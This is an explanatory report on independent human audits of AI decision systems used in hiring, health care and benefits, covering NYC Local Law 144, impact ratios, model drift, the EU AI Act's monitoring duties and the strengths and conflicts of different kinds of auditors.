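# Regular human audits of AI decision systems in use: who does them, what they need to know, and where they fall short

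## What an audit of a decision system in use is

A decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people by scoring, ranking or classifying them. An employer might use one to score applicants' résumés, with recruiters calling only the people near the top. A hospital might use one to estimate which patients are likely to get worse overnight, so that nurses check on them first. A benefits agency might use one to flag possible fraud, which can delay payment to someone who has done nothing wrong. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on real people. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system, or supplies the model inside it.

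An audit is a systematic check of a decision system in use against a stated claim, rule or standard, by someone other than the team that built it. Published definitions mostly agree on this. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. They count auditors employed by the same company as independent if they work separately from the engineers. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a newer textbook definition that doesn't mention independence, but adds that "evaluation" or "assurance" is probably the better name when a product team checks its own product.

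Auditors can examine a system before or after launch. Once it is in use, they can use its decisions about real applicants, patients or claimants as evidence.

### What an audit is not

Before release, a vendor's engineers test a system on data they have chosen and decide whether it is good enough to ship. The builders are checking their own work, so this isn't an audit. An independent auditor who examines the system before release has to simulate the expected use, because there is no record yet of how the system behaves, for example, at a particular hospital after the nurses there begin to rely on it.

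Monitoring is continuous measurement of a system in use, usually automated and run by the deployer or vendor. A benefits agency might have a dashboard that raises an alert when the share of flagged claims jumps from 4% to 9% in a week. An auditor will want the logs behind that alert, but the agency itself chose the measure and the alert threshold, and the dashboard can't show a harm that nobody thought to log. Monitoring and auditing overlap a little, since Diakopoulos allows for audits that run continuously, but in an audit someone outside the product team judges the results against a standard.

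A decision system still needs an audit when a staff member approves each decision, because the approver sees one file at a time. Suppose a recruiter confirms a system's rejection of 60 out of 100 women and 50 out of 100 men. Each rejection may look reasonable, and the gap appears only when somebody counts. An auditor should examine the approver as well as the system. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes an algorithm as one piece of a wider "decision architecture" that may include human review. The regulators want to know how the whole process treats people.

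An impact assessment is a document that an organisation writes before it uses a system. It predicts whom the system could harm and sets out what the organisation plans to do about it. It can be very useful to an auditor because it records the organisation's commitments. If a hospital wrote that its model would miss no more than one in twenty deteriorating patients, for example, the auditor can check whether the model has missed more than that.

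### The parts of an audit

Every audit needs an object, a standard, evidence, a finding, and someone who can act on the finding. Suppose a benefits agency has told the legislature that at least half of the claims its system flags turn out to be improper. The object is the system, in the version and with the settings that the agency used from January to June. The standard is the agency's stated rate of at least half. The evidence is a set of 400 flagged claims that investigators have since closed, of which 120 were improper. The finding is that 30% of the flags were right, so the agency's statement was false for that period. The agency's director can act on the finding by raising the score at which the system flags a claim, or by switching the system off.

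Real audits can go wrong at any of these points, including the choice of what is being audited. Birhane and colleagues insist on a named, concrete target, and their survey of the field left out studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves. Even with a named product, the auditor has to choose between examining the model, the product around it and the way the organisation governs both. Two employers may get identical scores from a vendor's résumé scorer, but one interviews everybody above 60 points and the other everybody above 80. Their results for men and women can differ a lot, and an audit of the scorer alone would miss that.

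Standards range from a loose list of principles to an exact threshold. The looser the standard, the less an audit can settle. If the agency had promised only that its system was "fair", the auditor and the director could argue about the 30% indefinitely. The UK regulators in the DRCF hold that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can offer advice but not assurance. That seems slightly too strong for a case like the benefits agency's, where the deployer has made a checkable claim, but it is true of much of the field.

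An audit also has to state the limits of its findings. Diakopoulos expects a strong audit to be clear about the questions it covered, the thresholds it used and the weaknesses in its data. The 400 closed files, for instance, contain no information about fraud that the system failed to flag. Diakopoulos also says bluntly that audits produce information but do not guarantee accountability. A journalist can publish the 30% figure, but only the director, a regulator or a court can make the agency change anything.

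Auditors differ mainly in their ties to the organisation:

- An internal auditor is on the organisation's own staff.
- A contracted auditor works for a firm that the organisation hires.
- An outside auditor, such as a regulator, researcher or journalist, has no tie to it.

The literature often uses only two labels, "internal" and "external", and uses them inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor under contract to the audited company as internal, including hired firms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts third-party audit firms as external, along with researchers and civil society groups. It therefore helps to check who paid for an audit described as "external".

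### From matched applicants to legal duties

Algorithm audits borrow from several older practices. According to Birhane and colleagues, company audit teams took many of their methods from finance, aerospace and medical devices. People who audit online platforms cite social science, specifically field experiments on discrimination. In these experiments, researchers sent employers pairs of job applicants, either trained actors or invented résumés, who had matching qualifications but differed in race or sex, and counted who heard back. The employer did not have to open any files or even know about the study.

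The same approach works on a website whose code is secret. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created 100 bots to watch videos on TikTok and observed what the app then recommended to them. Other auditors worked from records or from inside access. Verma and colleagues give the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The DRCF cites a case in which Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago's algorithms and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions. Academic work grew alongside these investigations. Birhane and colleagues searched mainly computing conferences and collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022.

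For most of this history, auditors chose their own targets and companies had no duty to take part. Legislators have begun to change that. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes many systems for hiring, health care and welfare as high-risk. As Verma and colleagues explain, the Act requires record-keeping for these systems and a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements before they go on the market. That assessment happens too early to be an audit of a system in use, although the logs would help someone who wanted to do one later. New York City had already passed a narrower law that requires a yearly audit.

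### Local Law 144

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. The law covers job applicants and employees up for promotion, in early screening as well as the final choice. The job generally must have some tie to an office in the city. The law does not cover searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

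The city set a narrow test for how much the tool must matter to the decision. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that weighs a résumé score equally with an interview, and never lets the score override other factors, does not need an audit.

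The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it is done. The audit has to compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but it does not have to compare them by age or disability.

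Normally the data must come from real use of the tool. Several employers may pool their records, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, the employers in the pool need not have been hiring for the same type of job. A pooled audit describes the tool's average behaviour across those employers, and the results for any one of them could be quite different.

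Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The New York City Council wrote that this notice should "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process". Under the city's later rule, candidates can still make this request, but employers do not have to provide an alternative.

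The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The total could become large, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective".

### The impact ratio and the missing pass mark

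The law's central calculation compares groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or approves. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the system recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men, the most-selected group, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

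Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate.

Worked examples in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule show how much one person's result can change a small group's impact ratio. In one example, a résumé screener assesses 2,571 people of known sex and race. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979 against men, which looks nearly equal. When sex and race are combined, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, but only 17 were assessed, of whom 7 advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary explains why and still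 gives the group's numbers.

Another of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of the Asian women score above the median, against three quarters of the Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups are again tiny (12 and 16 people), but even if they were large, Local Law 144 would not stop the employer from using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law does not require any specific action in response to an audit's results, and refers employers to the ordinary federal, state and city laws against discrimination. An employer complies with Local Law 144 by measuring and publishing the results. The law sets no pass mark, so an audit's standard has to come from somewhere else.

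In practice people use the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. The guidelines were still in the regulations of the EEOC, the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, in 2024 (EEOC, 2024). Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above 0.8. In the example above, the 40 women out of 100 give a ratio of exactly 0.8. With 39 the ratio would be 0.78, which would generally count as evidence of adverse impact.

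Under the guidelines, 0.8 is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period, which is one modest reason to repeat an audit. A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the guidelines allow an employer to defend the procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that it predicts job performance.

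The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal government's personnel office then removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued a final rule.

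New York's calculation does not depend on any of this, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule. The 0.8 threshold is less secure because it appears in the federal guidelines and not in the city's law. Even without the guidelines, employers would not be free to ignore a low ratio. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group will outlast the guidelines.

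## Deciding how often to audit

An audit describes how a system worked over a particular period. In the benefits example, the auditor examined flags from January to June, but the agency's director may still be relying on the finding a year later. By then the claimants, the investigators' habits or the software may have changed enough that the finding no longer holds.

### How a sound audit goes out of date

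Drift is a change in how a system behaves or performs after an audit, and it can happen even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a résumé scorer recommends 60% of applicants with experience and 30% of those without. In the year of the audit, half of the men and half of the women have experience, so the scorer recommends 45% of each group and the impact ratio is 1. The next year, the employer advertises through a training scheme for women new to the industry, and only 10% of the women who apply have experience. The scorer now recommends 33% of the women and still 45% of the men. The impact ratio has fallen to 0.73, although any given applicant would get the same score as before.

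Staff also change how they use a system. A recruiter might read every application in the first month and, a year later, open only those the system ranks highest. The rankings then influence hiring much more than they did during the audit. Groves (2024) warns in *Code & conduct*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study of auditing, that a system can look fair in a laboratory and still lead to discrimination because of how people use it in a particular setting.

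Sometimes the harm moves to a different step. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a case from ride-hailing. Researchers had documented discrimination in how drivers responded to passengers' requests, and the platforms then changed what drivers could see in a request. When Mejia and Parker looked again, they no longer found discrimination at that stage, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. An auditor who repeated only the original test would have reported that the problem was gone.

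A system's decisions can also distort the data that its next version learns from. Imagine two districts with 1,000 benefit claims each, 5% of them improper. The system flags 400 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and its flags are no better than chance. Investigators check the flagged claims and find 20 improper ones in the first district and 5 in the second. A new version trained on those records could learn that the first district has four times as many improper claims, and flag even more claims there. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists feedback loops of this kind among the reasons testing before release isn't enough.

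Finally, the vendor may change the model. Many decision systems now use a language model (software that reads and writes text) that the deployer reaches over the internet and does not control. Facchini cites an early example. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023, and found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them.

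### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

Epic supplies many US hospitals with patient-record software. It also supplies a model that scores patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published an independent check covering about 38,000 stays at the university's own hospital.

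Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. With the alert set at a level Epic recommended, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the findings. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

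It's unclear how much of this was drift, because the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic and the model may have performed this badly at their hospital from the first day. But a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would not have known either way.

### Facchini's repeated audit

Facchini tested how long an audit of a vendor's language model stays accurate. For an imaginary venture capital fund, a model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and changed the founder's name, pronouns and university. The names indicated gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This made 216 founders, and each model assessed every founder 25 times,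 so one complete test took 5,400 calls.

Facchini tested four models on September 14, 2025 and six models exactly a year later. Facchini tested six models again five weeks later, on October 18 and 19, 2026, on six different pitches. The study involved 248,400 calls over 13 months.

After a year, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name and by the same route. The table shows what happened to each model and how strongly it or its successor favoured founders from elite universities. This "elite premium" is the difference between the average investments in the two groups of founders, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the amounts vary.

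| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite premium in September 2025 | Elite premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027 | 0.47 | 0.37 (same model name) |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on June 1, 2026 | 0.42 | 0.41 (successor) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the route Facchini used on May 14, 2026 | 0.24 | 0.77 (successor) |
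| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on May 31, 2026 | 0.23 | 0.51 (successor) |

The models favoured elite founders in all 16 tests on the original pitch. In October 2026, with six pitches and six models, this premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since investors may sensibly value an elite degree, but uses it as a large, stable effect whose size an auditor could track.

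The size and form of the bias did change. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds. With Mistral, the direction of the change depends on the measure. The premium in the table more than doubled even though the gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

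The evidence of change is weaker for GPT-4.1, the only model that kept its name. Its elite premium fell by 0.10, or about a fifth, in one year. Facchini compared nine effects together, including those of gender and origin, and found a difference between the two years that would arise by chance only about one time in 200. However, no single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample and corrects for making nine comparisons. In a repeat five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September, so the one-year change does look larger than ordinary noise. But Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, which isn't enough to measure that noise properly.

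### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a vendor can change what a deployer gets. In version drift, the model stays the same but the vendor changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the vendor replaces or removes the model offered under a given name.

Version drift and product drift both happen in practice. Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model on July 1, 2026 with the same underlying model and a new safety filter, which is version drift. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. Google announced the switch in its list of changes but not in the model's responses, so a deployer that never read the list could have kept citing an audit of a model it no longer used.

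The distinction matters for scheduling because product drift usually has a public date and version drift often doesn't. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. An outside auditor may be unable to tell the two kinds of drift apart. Facchini couldn't say which one explained the change in GPT-4.1.

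Some vendors offer a "pinned" version, a name that is supposed to keep returning the same model. Pinning helps but doesn't rule out version drift. Facchini found that only Anthropic promised this without restrictions on the model itself, and its promise didn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

Vendors also promise little warning. Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found that the stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months. Google stated none for its stable models, Together AI two to three weeks, Anthropic 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave only three months' notice for the models in the study. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately.

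Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, while an audit result applies to a particular date, and suggests auditing a vendor's successive models as a group. This would help predict the direction of a bias, but it would be much less useful to an employer who needs to know whether an impact ratio is 0.85 or 0.75, because the size of the bias is what changed between models.

The study has other limits. It covers one task with simulated founders, and nobody checked whether people would read the names as Facchini intended. Three of the four comparisons between a model and its successor span a year, so they mix the effect of replacement with the effect of time. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two dates. The results don't apply to deployers that run a model on their own computers, since they decide when it changes. These limits don't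 affect the dates on which vendors withdrew three of the four models, and those dates are enough to show that a model can be withdrawn before its next yearly audit.

### Fixed, triggered and continuous checks

A deployer can schedule audits by the calendar, start one when something changes, or monitor the system continuously and have people investigate the alerts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares these options in the most detail. It is written for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Those models pose very different risks from a résumé scorer, but most of the trade-offs are the same.

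Professional auditors usually work at fixed intervals. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Scheduled audits are easy to budget for and hard for a manager to avoid. During a full audit, the auditor may also notice slow changes that never set off an alarm, such as recruiters gradually reading fewer applications.

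The weakness of periodic audits is the delay before they find a fault. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time in the year, an average of six months will pass before the next yearly audit begins. An employer that screens 2,000 applicants a month would put 12,000 people through the faulty system in that time. Quarterly audits would reduce the average delay to six weeks and the number of people affected to 3,000. But an audit often takes several weeks of work by the auditors and the staff they question, and Gomez and colleagues found few documented examples of quarterly audits even in high-risk industries. A quarter's data may also include too few people from small groups to support any conclusion about them.

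An audit triggered by an event focuses effort where something has changed. Facchini recommends this approach for systems built on a vendor's model. It works well for a new model version or a serious complaint, but it misses version changes that the vendor never announces and gradual changes with no obvious starting date. It also requires auditors who are available at short notice, and it adds work for staff who may already be dealing with the incident that triggered it.

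A vendor may give too little notice of a model change for even a rapid review. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is just long enough for one, but Together AI's two to three weeks is too short, and Google promises no minimum. A deployer with so little notice should have its test cases and scripts ready in advance, and be willing to stop using the system if the vendor switches models before the review is finished.

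Continuous monitoring is the quickest of the three to catch sudden changes in anything the deployer logs. A dashboard could show within days that the selection rate for women had dropped after a software update. Monitoring is much worse at measuring whether decisions were right. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that true outcomes may arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

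Monitoring is cheap per check but expensive to set up. Gomez and colleagues list the costs as building and maintaining the software, hiring specialists and protecting large amounts of sensitive data. Someone also has to handle false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks ten measures every week, and each check has a 5% chance of raising an alert when nothing is wrong. The hospital would get 10 × 52 × 0.05 = 26 false alarms a year. Lowering the chance to 1% would cut this to about five, but the hospital would be slower to notice real problems. If nobody has time to investigate the alerts, staff will learn to ignore them.

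Each approach misses things that another would catch, so it makes sense to combine them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that the leading AI developers have thorough periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as governance, along with reviews after major changes and automated checks on whatever changes fastest. For a deployer whose system affects people's jobs, health or income, a reasonable version would be a full audit every year, a narrower one after any important change, and weekly monitoring in between. A small employer that uses a simple scoring tool twice a year could monitor it less, but should still check it before each round of hiring.

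Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. The auditor in the benefits example could write that the 30% finding applies to version 3 of the system, with flags at scores above 70, for claims like those made from January to June. If the agency lowered the cut-off to 60 in September, it would be clear that the finding no longer described the system in use.

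### Triggers for a new audit

A trigger works only if somebody can tell when it has occurred. Facchini suggests recording which model answered each request, and treating a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason to re-audit instead of leaving it to the IT department. Gomez and colleagues add major control failures, enforcement action by regulators and data breaches. For a decision system in ordinary use, a practical list would be:

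- The vendor announces that it will retire, replace or redirect the model, or the logs show that a different version is answering.
- The vendor or deployer retrains the system, or changes its instructions, input data or settings.
- The deployer moves the cut-off score, or changes what happens to people on either side of it.
- The deployer starts using the system for a new type of job, patient, loan or benefit.
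- The mix of people changes noticeably, for example if a group goes from 10% of applicants to 20%.
- Staff begin to follow the system much more or less often, for example if recruiters used to override 20% of its recommendations and now override 5%.
- A group's selection rate or error rate crosses a limit set in the last audit.
- Several people make similar complaints, or the system contributes to a serious incident.
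- A court, regulator or researcher finds a fault in the same product at another organisation.
- The law or standard behind the last audit changes.

The percentages are only illustrations. The auditor and deployer should agree on their own figures in advance, because a manager who hasn't done so has an incentive to dismiss an unfavorable result as noise.

Not every trigger requires a full audit. If an employer moves its cut-off from 60 points to 80, the auditor can apply the new cut-off to the existing scores and recount who passes, perhaps in an afternoon. If the vendor replaces the model, the old scores are of little use and the auditor has to repeat the outcome tests. Facchini advises keeping the exact wording of the test prompts and the rules for recording results, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

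### What the law requires

Under New York's Local Law 144, a bias audit counts for one year. Facchini notes that this assumes the tool behaves much the same for the whole year. Suppose an employer's tool used Mistral's older model and was audited in January 2026. Mistral retired that model at the end of May, with more than seven months left on the audit. Whether the audit would still satisfy the law may depend on whether the tool counts as the same tool once its model is replaced. Either way, applicants would learn very little from it about the new model.

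The EU's AI Act relies more on monitoring. Two of its articles, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, require monitoring of high-risk systems but not an audit by someone else. *Article 72* requires vendors to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform "throughout their lifetime" and check that they still comply. *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions. If deployers have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using it.

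Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is too short for yearly audits, because a deployer that deleted its logs after six months would leave the auditor only half of the year to examine. Where data protection law permits, keeping the logs for about 15 months would cover the whole year and allow time for the audit.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay them because technical standards and national oversight bodies were running late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to those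 built into regulated products such as medical devices.

This delay covers the deployer's duties. The vendor's monitoring duty is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it applied from the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. It probably has little effect until the end of 2027, because the postponed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that vendors are supposed to monitor. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans.

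Under the amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will cover a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using an old hiring tool outside these rules as long as the vendor didn't significantly change its design, even if the applicants and the recruiters' habits had changed completely.

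In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. It required agencies to monitor these systems after launch, with testing and periodic human review where feasible, and to stop using any that fell short of its minimum practices. The 2024 memorandum it replaced was more specific, requiring a human review at least once a year and after significant changes. Neither memorandum applied to private employers, hospitals or lenders that used AI for their own purposes.

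### Whether monitoring makes human audits unnecessary

For some purposes, a deployer doesn't need to pay for a yearly audit, because software can check every decision as it happens. Software can recalculate selection rates every night far more cheaply than a person can, and it can detect a new model version on the day it appears. Gomez and colleagues add that collecting evidence automatically saves staff from repeated requests for logs and reports. An auditor who spends most of a visit recalculating figures the deployer already tracks is wasting time.

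Software can track several measures of fairness every day, but people have to decide which ones matter. ProPublica objected that false alarms from COMPAS, the court tool for predicting reoffending, fell unequally on Black and white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when they define fairness differently.

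A fixed measure can also miss a problem that has moved elsewhere. With DeepSeek's models, somebody had to think of checking who got funded at all. Similarly, the benefits agency doesn't know how much fraud there is among claims it never investigated. An auditor can ask investigators to examine a random sample of unflagged claims, which would show how much fraud the system misses and whether it singles out one district without good reason.

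The monitoring also needs checking, because a deployer can loosen its alert thresholds when the alerts become inconvenient. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that automated audit tools need oversight too, which could lead to an "infinite regress" of tools checking tools. An independent person can stop the regress by feeding in a few made-up cases with known faults, seeing whether the alerts go off, and then asking the staff what they did about the last ten real alerts.

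## Choosing who audits

An employer can have its résumé scorer audited by its own staff or by an outside firm. Regulators, researchers and journalists may also audit it uninvited. The auditors who can see the most of a system usually have ties to the organisation that uses it, which can discourage them from reporting a bad result. The table shows what is typical, though a law or contract can change any entry.

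| Auditor | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Code, logs, complaints and staff | The organisation, through salaries | Only what management releases | Harms that the organisation's own rules don't mention |
| Contracted firm | Whatever the contract allows | The deployer or vendor | Whatever the contract allows | Questions the client left out |
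| Regulator or public audit office | Records it has the legal power to demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Usually its findings, without trade secrets | Systems that nobody has complained about |
| Researcher, journalist or civil society group | Public records, test results and people's own accounts | Universities, publishers and donors | Anything the law allows | Causes hidden inside the system |

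### Internal auditors

An internal auditor may be able to open the logs on the first day. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) surveyed auditors and found that no internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, while 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of outside auditors did. The samples were very small (12 internal, 16 contracted and 11 outside auditors), but the pattern is unsurprising.

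Internal auditors can also start sooner. If an employer that screens 2,000 applicants a month takes three months to hire an outside firm, the system will score another 6,000 people before the audit begins. Internal auditors can sometimes catch a fault before it affects the public. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm it was considering after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants. The public learned of this in 2018 only because the press reported it.

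Managers have reasons to resist such findings. The usual protection, which Gomez and colleagues describe, is for internal auditors to report directly to the board, so the manager who bought the system can't suppress the result. A smaller organisation can employ one chief auditor who brings in specialists when needed. This keeps someone on staff who knows the system's history, and it limits how many outsiders handle sensitive records.

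The protection doesn't always hold. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Some companies prefer not to audit their own systems at all. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers would refuse to allow it, because a company that hasn't looked for harm can deny knowing about it.

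Even an honest internal auditor tends to check what the organisation already worries about. Raji and colleagues give the example of companies that build policing software. These companies sell to police forces, so they think about what officers need, which may be quite different from what people in the policed neighbourhoods want.

### Contracted firms

A contracted firm can bring experience from other clients, and its staff don't depend on the audited manager for promotion. The contract determines what they can examine. HireVue, which sells automated interviewing and hiring tools, hired the audit firm ORCAA to examine its work. ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside the company and reviewed HireVue's documentation for just one of its candidate assessments. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models.

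HireVue also controlled what the public learned. It announced the results through its own publicity channels and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics said HireVue had misrepresented the results, but most readers couldn't easily check whether it had. An audit firm that accepts these terms may do careful work and still have its name used to support claims it never tested.

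### Regulators and public audit offices

Public bodies can often demand records that a company would refuse to give a journalist, and they don't need the company's future business. Australia's competition regulator used such powers when it inspected Trivago's ranking algorithms. A public audit office can also check the regulator, as the New York State Comptroller's office did when it reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144.

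Public bodies can still miss problems for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software, which vendors let it run through a special interface that protects their trade secrets. According to Raji and colleagues, these tests did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had prompted NIST to look for these differences.

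Another problem is staffing. A 2022 bill in the US Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to help it oversee algorithms across the whole economy. An agency of that size has to choose its targets, and Raji and colleagues found that public inspections often begin with a complaint or a risk score. Complaints are useful, but some people are less likely to make them. Residents of low-income and minority areas, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets to the city. People whose job applications were rejected by an automated scorer may not complain because they don't know one was used.

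### Researchers, journalists and civil society groups

Outside auditors can investigate questions that a company would rather not fund. After Facebook said it would stop discrimination in its job and housing advertisements, repeated outside audits showed that the discrimination continued. If Facebook had been funding the auditors, it might have assigned them to something else by then.

Outside auditors are also freer to publish, and half of those in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues said they always disclosed their results. One journalist described sending the audited company the method, data and code before publication. The company has every reason to look for mistakes, so any finding that survives its review is stronger. Confidential audits lack this easy form of quality control.

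Outside auditors often see only what goes into a system and what comes out. A researcher might show that a résumé scorer ranks women lower but be unable to tell whether the cause is the training data, the cut-off score or a setting that one employer chose. Companies have also threatened outside auditors with legal action. Nobody assigns these auditors their targets, and Raji and colleagues warn that academics may choose questions because the answers would be new, when the people affected need someone to repeat a routine test on their local benefits system.

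### When the audited company chooses and pays

Most commercial audits have a conflict of interest. Suppose a firm charges an employer $50,000 for an annual audit, and the chance that the employer keeps the firm for another four years is 90% if the result is good but 50% if it is bad. A bad report then costs the firm 0.4 × 4 × $50,000 = $80,000 in expected fees, which is more than it earns from the audit itself. If the firm also sells the employer $200,000 of consulting a year and would lose that too, the cost rises to $400,000.

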